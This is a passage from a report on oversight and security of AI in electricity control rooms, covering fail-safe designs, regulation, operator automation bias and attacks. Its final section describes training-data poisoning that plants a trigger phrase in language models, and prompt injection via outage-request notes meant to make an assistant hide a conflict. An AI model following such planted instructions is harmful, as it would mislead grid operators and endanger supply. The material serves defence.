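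Like a flaw that a backup shares with the main system, shared data can cancel most of the benefit of checking. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe and the check misses 1% of unsafe proposals. If the errors are independent, an unsafe action gets through once in 100,000 proposals. But if 10% of the unsafe proposals come from bad data that the check also uses, and it misses all of those, the rate becomes

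0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00011

or about one in 9,200. Improving the check's calculations would barely help, since more than nine-tenths of the remaining failures come from the shared data.

### The Simplex design

When a run-time check rejects an action, an automatic controller still has to do something next. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex design for this situation. A complex controller runs the equipment most of the time, and a small decision program switches control to a simple, trusted controller before the complex one can push the system beyond recovery. In Sha's later example, the Boeing 777, the main flight controller was new and sophisticated, while the secondary controller used the control laws of the older 747.

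The difficult part is choosing when to switch. Suppose a learned controller manages the voltage at a substation, where the upper limit is 420 kilovolts. The trusted controller follows a fixed rule that connects reactors to lower the voltage. The decision program should give it control at

V_switch = V_max − r(T + d)

where r is the fastest plausible rise in voltage, T the time between checks and d the delay before the reactors take effect. If the voltage can rise by 0.1 kilovolts a second, checks come every 30 seconds and the reactors need 20 seconds, the program should switch at 415 kilovolts. At 419 it would be too late, because the voltage could pass the limit in ten seconds.

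This formula assumes that the trusted controller still has reactors to connect. The decision program must therefore also switch to the trusted controller when the learned controller has used too many reactors, even if the voltage looks good.

The program shouldn't return control as soon as the voltage drops below 415, because the two controllers may then keep taking over from each other. It could wait until the voltage has stayed below 412 for ten minutes and an operator has agreed.

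The Simplex design suits tasks that a simple method can handle adequately, such as controlling the voltage at one substation. It's harder to apply to switching across a national grid, because there may be no simple controller that can recover from every arrangement the complex one might choose. For dispatch, the existing optimiser could serve as the trusted controller, since its solutions satisfy explicit constraints and operators have years of experience with it.

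### Widening and withdrawing authority

A company should write down the conditions for changing an algorithm's authority before the algorithm goes into service, when nobody is yet defending a favourite product. CISA and its partners similarly advise thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. The numbers here are illustrative:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| An input leaves the range in which engineers tested the algorithm | Drop to advisory use at once, automatically |
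| One forecast error exceeds half the reserves | Use the backup forecast and investigate |
| The run-time check rejects 5 of 40 proposals in a day, when 2% is normal | Suspend active control |
| Small errors accumulate in one direction | Retrain or recalibrate, then test again |
| The vendor changes the model | Return to shadow mode |

If the normal rejection rate is 2% and rejections are independent, five or more rejections among a day's 40 proposals would happen by chance on only about one day in 850. The check stopped all five proposals, so the algorithm may not have caused any harm that day, but something has probably changed.

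Gradual drift needs a different test. The agencies suggest statistical process control, a family of methods from factory quality control. One of these methods keeps a running total of a forecast's errors. If eₜ is today's error, the total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − 25)

Suppose the daily errors typically vary by 100 megawatts around zero. Subtracting 25 from the running total each day keeps ordinary errors from building up, and the staff investigate when the total passes 800. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, an unbiased forecast would cause a false alarm about once in two years. If the forecast became 50 megawatts too high on average, this check would usually catch it in about a month. A second total with the signs reversed can catch forecasts that are too low.

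The operator on shift should be able to withdraw the algorithm's authority immediately, without asking a manager or the vendor, and restoring it should require a separate review. CISA's guidance recommends contracts that let the company control when AI features are on or off and require the vendor to disclose any sign that the product can give improper advice.

Widening the algorithm's authority should take longer. When the company decides whether to remove the approval step, it should count rejected proposals that would have caused overloads as failures. Suppose operators have reviewed 1,000 proposals, rejected 30 and carried out 970 without trouble. The 970 alone would suggest a failure rate below about 0.3%, but if simulation shows that 20 of the rejected proposals would have caused overloads, the algorithm's failure rate was 2%. Under active control, all 20 could have gone ahead.

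The company can then widen the algorithm's authority in stages. The algorithm might start with corrections of up to 10 megawatts at one substation during the day, when more staff are present. The company can raise the cap or add a second substation once it has evidence from enough separate episodes.

Frequent updates limit how far this process can go, because each new version needs its own evidence. If a vendor updates the model monthly and 20 relevant episodes occur each month, a perfect record shows only that the failure rate is below about 14%. A company that wants to grant the algorithm active control will probably have to freeze the version for a long time.

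The company also has to know when the version changes. The North American cybersecurity standard CIP-010 requires companies to record a baseline configuration for important systems, including software versions and security patches, and to manage changes to it. But Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor's model update can change a tool's behaviour without changing the recorded baseline. This could happen when the model runs on the vendor's servers and the control room's software stays the same. Running a fixed set of test questions every night would give the company some chance of noticing the change.

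### European rules for safety components

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, prepare technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

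One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

The law mentions electricity but covers only some control-room algorithms. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions that must all be met. The system must be a safety component, its use must concern one of the listed services, and a government must have designated the company using it as a critical entity. A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, so tools that only inform people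 or improve efficiency do not qualify.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples for electricity:

| AI system | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Demand forecast | No |
| Forecast of grid imbalances every 15 minutes | No |
| Warning to the control centre of an impending outage | No |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
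| Anomaly detection that a human operator checks, to enrich decision-making | No |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart because a person makes the decision in both cases. An alarm summary could resemble either. The examples don't include switching orders. An algorithm that sheds load to save the grid would most likely count as high-risk, since limiting damage is one of the safety functions in the guidelines.

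The legal test differs from an engineering one in how it treats the imbalance forecast. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but leaves it out because the link to harm is not direct. A control room that followed only the legal classification would pay too little attention to forecasts that determine which power stations are ready. The guidelines are still a draft, and Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

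The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald, though systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. This encourages companies to install systems early and then avoid major changes, which is a poor incentive because the grid keeps changing and models need retraining. The Act does not apply to Britain's control rooms.

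### New York's reports and North American standards

New York's Public Service Commission voted on 17 September 2026 to require utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. Utilities must explain how they use AI and what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, by about mid-November. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) describes the measure as an audit covering gas, water and electric utilities.

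A reporting requirement could give regulators their first reliable list of the algorithms utilities use, though it does not limit what those algorithms may do. The type of model is a poor guide to risk, since a generative model might draft customer letters or switching orders. The reports will be much more useful if utilities also state how much authority each system has and who can stop it.

NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association summarised for its members. The white paper isn't binding, and NERC has no reliability standard written specifically for learned algorithms in control rooms. Its cybersecurity standards apply to the systems these algorithms run on, but HSI's *AI in the Control Room* notes that their drafters did not have self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind. NERC sent federal regulators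 new proposals in November 2026, but *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that these deal with data centres and other computational loads.

The general reliability standards apply whatever software a company uses. Transmission operators must staff their real-time desks with certified people and make sure someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. A company that gave an algorithm active control would still have both duties and be responsible if the algorithm broke an operating limit.

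## Keeping operators able to catch errors

The company is accountable for an algorithm's mistakes, but the operator on shift has to catch many of them. Putting a person in front of the screen isn't enough to make that possible. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Their framework covers high-risk AI in general, but the warning applies to control rooms too.

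### What an operator needs

Suppose that at 14:10 an algorithm recommends lowering a power station's output by 80 megawatts because it predicts that a line will otherwise overheat and trip at 14:30. To judge the recommendation, the operator needs information that doesn't come from the algorithm, such as a direct reading from the line's meter.

The operator also needs time to check the recommendation. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action takes to work. If the power station needs 12 minutes to lower its output, the last time to decide is 14:18, which leaves the operator eight minutes. If the recommendation arrived at 14:17 instead, the operator could do little except approve it.

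Eight minutes help only an operator skilled enough to see that this is the wrong power station, or that 80 megawatts is far too much. The operator also needs more than a "reject" button to intervene, because an operator who rejects the proposal at 14:18 with no other remedy ready will still lose the line. Operators must also be free to refuse. They will sometimes reject good advice, and if managers treat every such case as a failure, operators will soon approve everything.

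Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over from an AI system that has failed and detecting an error while the system still seems to work. To take over, operators mainly need to know the current state of the grid, but to detect an error they also need something on the screen that reveals it.

### Automation bias and loss of awareness

Automation bias can make people follow a machine's bad advice and also overlook problems the machine hasn't reported. In a classic 1999 aviation study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. All the students had the same instruments, but some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it.

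Something similar happened in Ohio in 2003, when a neighbouring utility phoned FirstEnergy about a tripped line and FirstEnergy's operator trusted the silent alarm system over the caller.

Habitual approval develops more gradually. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier et al., 2020) describes how experienced operators at the French transmission company RTE handle familiar situations by intuition and save slow reasoning for unusual ones, which works well unless an unusual situation looks familiar. If an assistant makes one recommendation every five minutes and 1% are wrong, an operator sees a wrong one about every eight hours, after about 99 correct ones.

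An operator who loses situational awareness no longer knows what the grid is doing or where it is heading. Suppose an algorithm has kept a region's voltage steady all afternoon by connecting reactors, and control passes to the operator at 17:00. The operator then has a few minutes to discover that only one reactor is left to connect, which anyone who had been switching them by hand would already know.

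Over months, operators may also lose the skill to solve such problems. Marot, Rozier and colleagues consider over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms, and recommend regular manual problem-solving. CIGRE repeats a related concern from financial markets, that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven results affect operations. Boredom makes these problems worse, and according to Mussi and colleagues, current decision-support systems often add to the monotonous monitoring that people do badly.

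### A trial with seven contingencies

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a machine-learning adviser in a replica control room. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) reports results from a pilot with one participant, because pandemic limits on room capacity ruled out a full team.

The participant trained for a day on a test grid that was new to him. He then worked through seven scenarios in which losing a line or transformer would violate the grid's limits, and had to find and carry out a remedy. He did each scenario both with and without a tool called ACAT, which builds a remedy by comparing the grid with known stable states and uses a neural network to check whether the remedy would cause new violations. He always had an operations manual and could ignore ACAT's advice.

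The researchers timed him and calculated two penalties, one for how much he changed the grid and one for any limits still violated at the end. He also rated his trust and workload after each trial, and wore a harness that recorded his heartbeat, because the intervals between beats vary less under mental strain. In the table, lower penalties are better:

| Scenario | Time with ACAT | Penalty for changes, without → with ACAT | Penalty for remaining violations, without → with ACAT |
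|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage after losing a line (easy) | 78% shorter | 77 → 296 | 0 → 0 |
| Overloads after losing a line (easy) | 51% longer | 568 → 491 | 0 → 0 |
| Overload after losing a transformer (medium) | 96% longer | 369 → 182 | 0 → 0 |
| Risk of voltage collapse after losing a line (medium) | 19% longer | 448 → 592 | 0 → 0 |
| Voltage collapse after losing a transformer (medium) | 49% shorter | 203 → 370 | 46 → 79 |
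| Possible blackout, with contingency analysis not working (hard) | 33% longer | 565 → 876 | 0.9 → 0 |

The table omits an easy scenario that he solved from memory when ACAT was available.

It is hard to tell whether ACAT slowed him down. He took longer with ACAT in four scenarios, but in three of them he did the ACAT trial first, so he may have spent the extra time understanding the problem. ACAT had no statistically significant effect on his times. His heartbeat data suggested more strain with ACAT in three scenarios and less in one, but his own workload ratings hardly differed on average.

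His trust in ACAT was low even when he did well with it. In five of the seven scenarios, his average trust rating was 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the operations manual. One of the five was the easy overload scenario, in which he changed the grid less with ACAT than without it. He did that scenario with ACAT first, so practice can't explain the better result.

He had good reasons to be wary, though. ACAT recommended load shedding too often, and he solved every scenario without it. The tool also identified places by number instead of substation name, so he had to translate its advice before he could use it. A developer could fix that in an afternoon, but in a real emergency, translating could delay an operator by minutes.

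His worst final result with ACAT came from his own overconfidence. In the scenario where voltage collapsed after the loss of a transformer, he found a remedy in the study copy of the grid that removed every violation. On the simulated live console, he left out one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident that the grid didn't need it, and some violations remained. A run-time check on the final command could have caught the omission.

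A trial with one participant on an unfamiliar grid can't show how operators in general would behave. ACAT was also an early prototype, rated 3 on a 9-point scale of technical readiness. More importantly for oversight, the researchers did not plant wrong recommendations to see how many he would catch. The trial is most useful as a model for a larger one that includes this test.

### Operators at work in the Netherlands

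Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed eight operators at the Dutch transmission company TenneT during normal operation over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. The operators looked at forecasts often but checked them against live readings before deciding, because they were responsible for the outcome. The forecasts ran only every one to three hours and didn't indicate why a problem would occur.

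During one shift, an overload appeared that no forecast had shown. The senior operator quickly isolated part of the grid to reroute the power, which relieved the overload but temporarily increased the risk elsewhere. The operator then searched several separate systems for the cause, comparing forecasts with actual output. Koster concludes that such checking takes much time and mental effort, and that the grid stays at risk until the final solution is in place.

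These operators were used to doubting their tools because the forecasts were often out of date. If TenneT switched to forecasts that were nearly always right, operators would have less to check and less reason to keep doubting them. Koster's study covered one working day and didn't measure how many errors the operators caught.

Newer assistants still mostly leave the decision to people. In April 2026, the German research organisation Fraunhofer presented its GridCompanion assistant at a conference in Leipzig. It helps control-room staff with analysis but does not intervene in the grid, according to VDE (2026). The European research project AI4REALNET (2026) is developing an open-source grid assistant with an alarm function. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project's evaluation plan has 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, and protocols for measuring operators' workload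 and trust. Trust scores alone would be weak evidence of safety unless the evaluators also count the errors operators catch.

A similar question arises in air traffic control, where supervisors decide when to split a busy region of airspace between more controllers. Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of RTE, TenneT and Portugal's air traffic service, describe possible AI systems for this task. Some would need the supervisor's approval for each change, while others would let the supervisor revise it only afterwards. They consider it an open question how far effective human oversight is feasible. Their article is a perspective on several industries and doesn't report a trial.

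### One missed error a day

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a dispatcher who watches the grid in five-minute steps. An AI assistant recommends actions and shows their predicted effects and its confidence. The dispatcher can accept a recommendation, ask for more information or look for a different action.

Suppose such an assistant makes a recommendation at every step, or 288 a day, and 1% are wrong. That is about three errors a day. If the operators catch 70% of them, the number they miss each day is

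288 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.86

or about 315 a year. Many of these would only waste some money, but an operator can't know in advance which ones are dangerous.

The 70% depends on how much time the operators have. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes and catches 90% of errors, while a quick glance catches 20%. If the operators properly check a fraction f of the recommendations and glance at the rest, their catch rate is

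0.9f + 0.2(1 − f) = 0.2 + 0.7f

To reach 70%, they have to check about 71% of the recommendations properly, which takes nearly seven hours of work a day. The result changes quickly when they are busy or less careful:

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Properly checked | Errors caught | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1% | 71% | 70% | 0.9 |
| A disturbance halves the time for checking | 1% | 36% | 45% | 1.6 |
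| The same disturbance is also unfamiliar to the algorithm | 3% | 36% | 45% | 4.8 |
| A better algorithm, but operators check less | 0.5% | 14% | 30% | 1.0 |

In the third row, more than five times as many errors get through as on an ordinary day, because the algorithm is least reliable when the operators are busiest. In the last row, the vendor has halved the error rate, yet more errors get through than before. The improvement helps only if the operators still catch more than 40% of the remaining errors.

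Operators will also reject some good advice. If they reject 5% of the 285 correct recommendations they receive each day, they will wrongly reject about 14 and rightly reject two, so about seven in eight rejections will be mistakes. A manager who looked only at that ratio might tell operators to intervene less, which would let more errors through.

A run-time check would stop some wrong recommendations before the operator sees them, but mostly those with obvious errors, such as overloads that show up in the calculation. The remaining errors would be harder to spot, so an operator who caught 70% of all errors in a test without the check would catch a smaller share of these.

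### An assistant that warns operators in advance

If the assistant could identify the few recommendations most likely to be wrong, operators could concentrate on those. Marot, Donnot and colleagues tested a version of this idea in a competition with about 100 participants (*Learning to run a power network with trust*, 2021). Each agent ran a simulated grid for 24 test weeks and could send an alarm when it had low confidence in its actions. The alarm had to specify the part of the grid where trouble was likely.

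Too many alarms would wear out an operator, so each alarm used one point of an "attention budget", which recovered by 1.5 points a day up to a maximum of three. An alarm scored highest when it came 35 minutes before a blackout. An alarm in the last ten minutes came too late for an operator to study the problem, and one more than an hour ahead was too vague to be useful.

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. The winner's other three alarms came just ten minutes before the blackout. Such failures often came soon after the simulated opponent disconnected a high-voltage line.

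The winner sent an average of 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test. It had only eight blackouts, so most of its alarms were for problems that did not lead to one. A real operator might start to ignore the alarms. No human operators took part in the competition, and the attention budget is only a rough model of how people respond to alarms.

Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules on two weaker agents, neither of which completed any of 24 month-long scenarios:

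| Alarm rule | Valid alarms for an agent that did nothing | Valid alarms for an agent that searched for remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Warn if a line is out of service and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Also warn if losing another line would cause an overload | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The agent that did nothing failed for simple reasons, so an overload was a good sign that it was about to fail. The other agent fixed many overloads itself, which made alarms about them unnecessary and used up its budget. Its remaining failures were more complicated. If better assistants follow this pattern, their failures will become rarer but harder to warn about.

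### When the confidence is wrong

An assistant that warns about some of its errors can make operators less careful about the others. Suppose the operators catch 90% of errors that come with a warning, but only 30% of the rest, because they take silence as a sign that all is well. If the assistant warns about a fraction w of its errors, the operators catch

0.9w + 0.3(1 − w)

At w = 0.6, the result is 66%, which is worse than the 70% they caught with no warnings. The warnings help only if they cover more than two-thirds of the errors. The winner of the 2021 competition warned before 63% of its blackouts. That figure isn't directly comparable, since it counts simulated blackouts and not wrong recommendations, but it suggests that even a good warning system could miss the two-thirds threshold.

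Errors that trigger no warning may also be the worst ones. In the earlier example of a faulty meter, the false reading raised a model's confidence from 88% to 99.8%. An assistant that relied on this score would not warn the operator about the error.

Some warnings should therefore come from outside the model, such as from simple input checks or a conventional forecast that gives a very different answer. A control room can also test the confidence score against its own records. If the assistant reports 95% confidence in each of 1,000 recommendations, about 50 should be wrong. If 150 are wrong, operators should stop relying on the score until someone has corrected it. As with forecasts, though, a score that is accurate on average can still be unreliable in emergencies.

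### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can help an operator find an error, but it can also make the error more convincing. Researchers can distinguish these effects by asking people to decide before and after they see the algorithm's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this method in another field, detecting cyberattacks on drones. It measures how often people who are initially wrong switch to the AI's correct answer, and how often people who are initially right keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

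Here is how the two measures might look in a control-room trial. Suppose operators disagree with the algorithm in 100 cases. They are wrong in 60 of these and right in 40:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Operator starts out wrong and accepts correct advice | 30 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Operator starts out right and rejects wrong advice | 32 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Correct final decisions | 62 of 100 | 64 of 100 |

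The explanations slightly improve the total, and a survey would probably find that trust had risen. But the operators reject only half as many wrong recommendations as before. If accepting wrong advice can cause a blackout and rejecting good advice costs only a little money, the control room is worse off.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made participants in their experiments more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was right. The participants were ordinary people, not grid operators, and their tasks were judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law-school admission test.

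The trial at Pacific Northwest suggests that an operator may want more practical help than an explanation of how the algorithm works. The participant gave ACAT an average of 2.6 out of 5 for knowing what it would do next time, but 1.9 for understanding how it would help with his decisions. The researchers concluded that more transparency might not be enough to build trust, because the recommendations also had to improve.

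Mussi and colleagues argue that simple explanations can require blind trust, and prefer tools that let operators explore. With such a tool, an operator might ask what happens if the power station lowers its output by 40 megawatts instead of 80, and see the new flows. The most useful explanation is a claim that the operator can test in the study copy of the grid, such as "Line 7 will carry 130 megawatts if line 4 trips".

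### Displays and comparisons

An independent display should show some measurements that neither the algorithm nor the state estimator has processed. A small panel with direct readings from the most important lines could reveal, for example, that a line had tripped although the software still showed it in service. However, Marot, Rozier and colleagues describe operators who already have to watch dozens of screens, so the panel should probably replace an existing display.

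Software can make operators consider more than one answer by giving them options to compare. TenneT's GridOptions tool offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines over the next 24 hours, with evidence for and against each, so the operator has to choose between them and can't simply accept or reject one. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. The design is meant to make operators less likely to rely on the tool too much or too little, but the paper notes that it still needs measures of uncertainty and reliability.

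*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a slightly different design, in which an assistant ranks possible switching actions in less than a second and the operator tests them in a power-flow simulation before choosing. A ranked list is better than a single recommendation, but a tired operator may test only the first item.

Under a stricter method, operators enter their own answer before they see the algorithm's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people planning healthier meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chose its display based on operators' preferences might choose the wrong one. The method also takes time, so it is much better suited to preparing a switching order for tomorrow than to dealing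 with a line that will trip in eight minutes.

### Planted errors and staffing

Real errors are too rare for utilities to measure how well operators catch them. At an error rate of 1%, operators would have to review about 5,000 recommendations to see 50 wrong ones, and nobody would know how many they had missed. In a simulator, trainers can plant 50 errors and count how many the operators catch. If they catch 35, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%.

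The planted errors should include plausible ones, such as a recommendation based on a meter that stopped an hour ago, and cases where the algorithm fails to flag a problem. Trainers should also repeat the test with alarms sounding and phones ringing, because a quiet simulator measures the first row of the missed-error table, while the third row matters in an emergency. People are also more alert when they expect a test. Airport security reduces this problem by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray screens during normal work. A control room can't safely send false recommendations to operators who might act on them, so it has to hide its planted errors in long simulator sessions of mostly good advice.

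Operators can use these measures on an ordinary shift only if enough staff are on duty. Suppose the assistant saves eight hours of study work a day, but operators spend almost seven hours checking its recommendations. The net saving is just over one hour. If the company cuts eight hours of staff time, operators will no longer have time for most of the checking, and the share of errors they catch could fall from 70% towards the 20% caught with a quick glance. Staffing should also reflect the workload during a disturbance, when there is the least time to call in more people.

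## Protecting the algorithm and its data from attack

An attacker can plant errors in the live system, much as trainers do in a simulator to test operators, but will prefer errors that operators miss. In the earlier examples, failures were mostly treated as chance events, but an attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

Control rooms had to defend their software before they used AI, and CISA points out that ordinary measures such as access control, encryption and auditing still apply to AI systems. An opaque algorithm gives attackers new openings. They may be able to alter the measurements it receives or the data it learns from, and a language model may follow instructions hidden in a document. The algorithm may also bring in another vendor, a new store of confidential grid data and a new connection into operational technology (OT). Opacity makes tampering harder to find, because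 staff can't spot a change by reading a neural network's weights.

### False measurements that agree with each other

A state estimator detects a broken meter when its reading disagrees with the others. In the earlier example, the software flagged a meter that showed 300 megawatts when the surrounding readings implied 400. If an attacker altered that meter and every other reading that bears on the same flow, so that all were consistent with the line carrying 300 megawatts, the estimator would find no disagreement to flag.

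In the estimator's notation, an honest reading is zᵢ = hᵢ(x) + eᵢ, where x is the true state of the grid and eᵢ the meter's ordinary error. The coordinated false readings are zᵢ = hᵢ(x′) + eᵢ, where x′ is a state the grid could be in but isn't. The estimator settles close to x′, where the sum it minimises is about

J(x′) = Σ eᵢ² / σᵢ²

False readings that are consistent with one another leave the residual no larger than unaltered readings would. The residual test measures disagreement among the readings, so it can't detect them. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter demonstrated this weakness in 2009 on standard test grids, and *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) continues the research.

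A learned model that receives x′ will give an answer appropriate to x′. Its confidence may also look normal, since x′ can resemble the grid's state on an ordinary afternoon. Contingency analysis and the run-time check will carry the same error if they start from the same estimate. Accidental bad data rarely causes this problem, because the errors from broken meters aren't coordinated.

The attacker in this scenario needs detailed knowledge of the grid and control over many readings at once. Someone with that much access could usually do damage more quickly by opening circuit breakers. No official investigation has publicly blamed a blackout on coordinated false measurements. But the Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, hid the damage it was doing to Iranian uranium centrifuges by replaying normal readings to operators.

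One protected measurement can be enough to reveal false data. If a protected meter with a typical error of 10 megawatts still shows 400 when the false state implies 300, the gap is ten times the typical error, which adds 100 (ten squared) to the sum and sets off the alarm again. The meter's readings have to reach the control room by a separate route, and the meter protects only the flows that affect its reading. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) builds the circuit equations into a learned estimator, which can help with readings that violate those equations, but the control room needs outside evidence to detect false readings that satisfy them.

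### Attacks on what a model reads and learns

A demand forecast uses weather data from outside the company, which may be easier to alter than readings from dozens of substation meters. In a 2019 simulation, Yize Chen, Yushi Tan and Baosen Zhang changed only the temperatures that a forecasting model received from an online weather service. They could push the forecast up or down far enough to raise costs or lead to load shedding, without knowing how the model worked inside.

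Small changes to input data can shift a forecast substantially when they are all in the same direction. Suppose a forecast averages the temperatures from 25 weather stations, and each is typically wrong by one degree. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the average is off by about 0.2 degrees, or 20 megawatts at Santee Cooper's figure of 100 megawatts per degree. If an attacker raises all 25 readings by one degree, the forecast moves by 100 megawatts.

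An attacker who alters weather data is more realistic than one who rewrites a whole region's meters, because tampering with a single data feed may be enough. However, checking the feed against a second weather service would expose a large change, and the grid's reserves would normally cover the forecast error from a small one.

Corrupted training data can cause harm long after the attack. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of several sizes on text that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Anyone can publish 250 web pages, so this attack is realistic for models trained on public text. However, gibberish is easy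 to notice, and the study did not test subtler harm.

A utility's own archive would be much harder for an attacker to reach, but the usual accuracy test might not reveal tampering with it. A model that learned the wrong answer to 500 of the 1.05 million snapshots in a ten-year archive could still score 99.95%.

Language models are also vulnerable in use to what CISA calls prompt injection. The model receives its task and its documents as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from the rest. California's Genie, for example, reads free-form notes that other companies write in outage requests. An attacker could write a note intended to make such an assistant leave a conflict out of its summary.

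Filters can catch many of these notes, but an attacker can reword and resend them. If a filter stops 99% and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Designers should assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions in a hostile note, and limit what it can do. If the assistant can only draft a summary, the operator still has the original requests, but if it can change the outage software, a false entry could spread to later studies.

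### Vendors, grid data and new connections

In 2020 investigators found that attackers had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, whose software helps companies manage their networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. It carried SolarWinds' digital signature, which lets customers check who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since it was signed. The signature was valid because the attackers had altered the software before the company signed it.

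A signed model has the same limitation. The signature can show that the control room received the version the vendor released, but not that the vendor's training data and computers were free of tampering. The signature is still valuable, because without it the control room can't be sure which version it tested.

A vendor may also hold the utility's data. CISA considers network diagrams, equipment inventories and operating sequences especially valuable to attackers because they stay useful for years. Live voltage readings normally lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may retain traces. Collecting all this data in one place for training makes it a better target than it was when scattered across separate systems. CISA advises companies to find out where vendors store the data and whether foreign governments could demand access to it.

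Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A utility that has spent years separating its control network from the internet could reconnect the two by installing one of these devices.

### What recent attacks on power systems achieved

Investigations of real attacks give a better idea of attackers' methods than simulations do:

| Attack | Effect on electricity | AI involved? |
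|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Over 225,000 customers lost power | None reported |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Part of the city lost power for about an hour | None reported |
| Wind and solar farms in Poland, December 2025 | None; at least 30 sites lost contact with grid operators | None reported |
| Two heat and power plants in Poland, same day | One turbine stopped; no customer lost supply | None reported |
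| Small generator in Britain, July 2026 | Reportedly shut down for four days | Unknown |
| Industrial controllers in the US, 2026 | No destructive attack confirmed in the official warning | Yes, to write attack scripts |

The intruders in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid used legitimate credentials to operate circuit breakers remotely, according to an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial security team (*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, 2016). They therefore did not need to deceive a state estimator. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security at George Mason University (2016) describes the resulting outage as the first publicly acknowledged one caused by a cyberattack and says it lasted less than ten hours.

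The attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 came during snow and freezing weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes damage to the equipment that grid companies used to monitor and control the wind and solar farms. The farms kept generating electricity, and even if all 30 had stopped, the loss would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. The attackers also tried to erase data at a plant that heats nearly half a million homes and businesses, but its security software blocked them.

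The weaknesses were ordinary. Remote access required only a password, and many devices still had their default passwords. Some controllers could check the signature on new software, but their owners had not turned the check on.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intruders from a wind farm to a second, smaller plant through the local grid company's private mobile network. Devices on that network could connect to one another, so a break-in at one site exposed another. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route and advises companies to trust such a network no more than the internet. The same caution should apply to an AI vendor's "private" connection.

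Neither CERT Polska report describes an attack on a learned algorithm. AI probably helped write one malicious script, which the attackers used at a manufacturing company, not at the energy sites. CERT Polska attributes part of the script to a language model because that part has nonsensical comments and a different coding style. It was meant to destroy files quickly but was slower than overwriting them.

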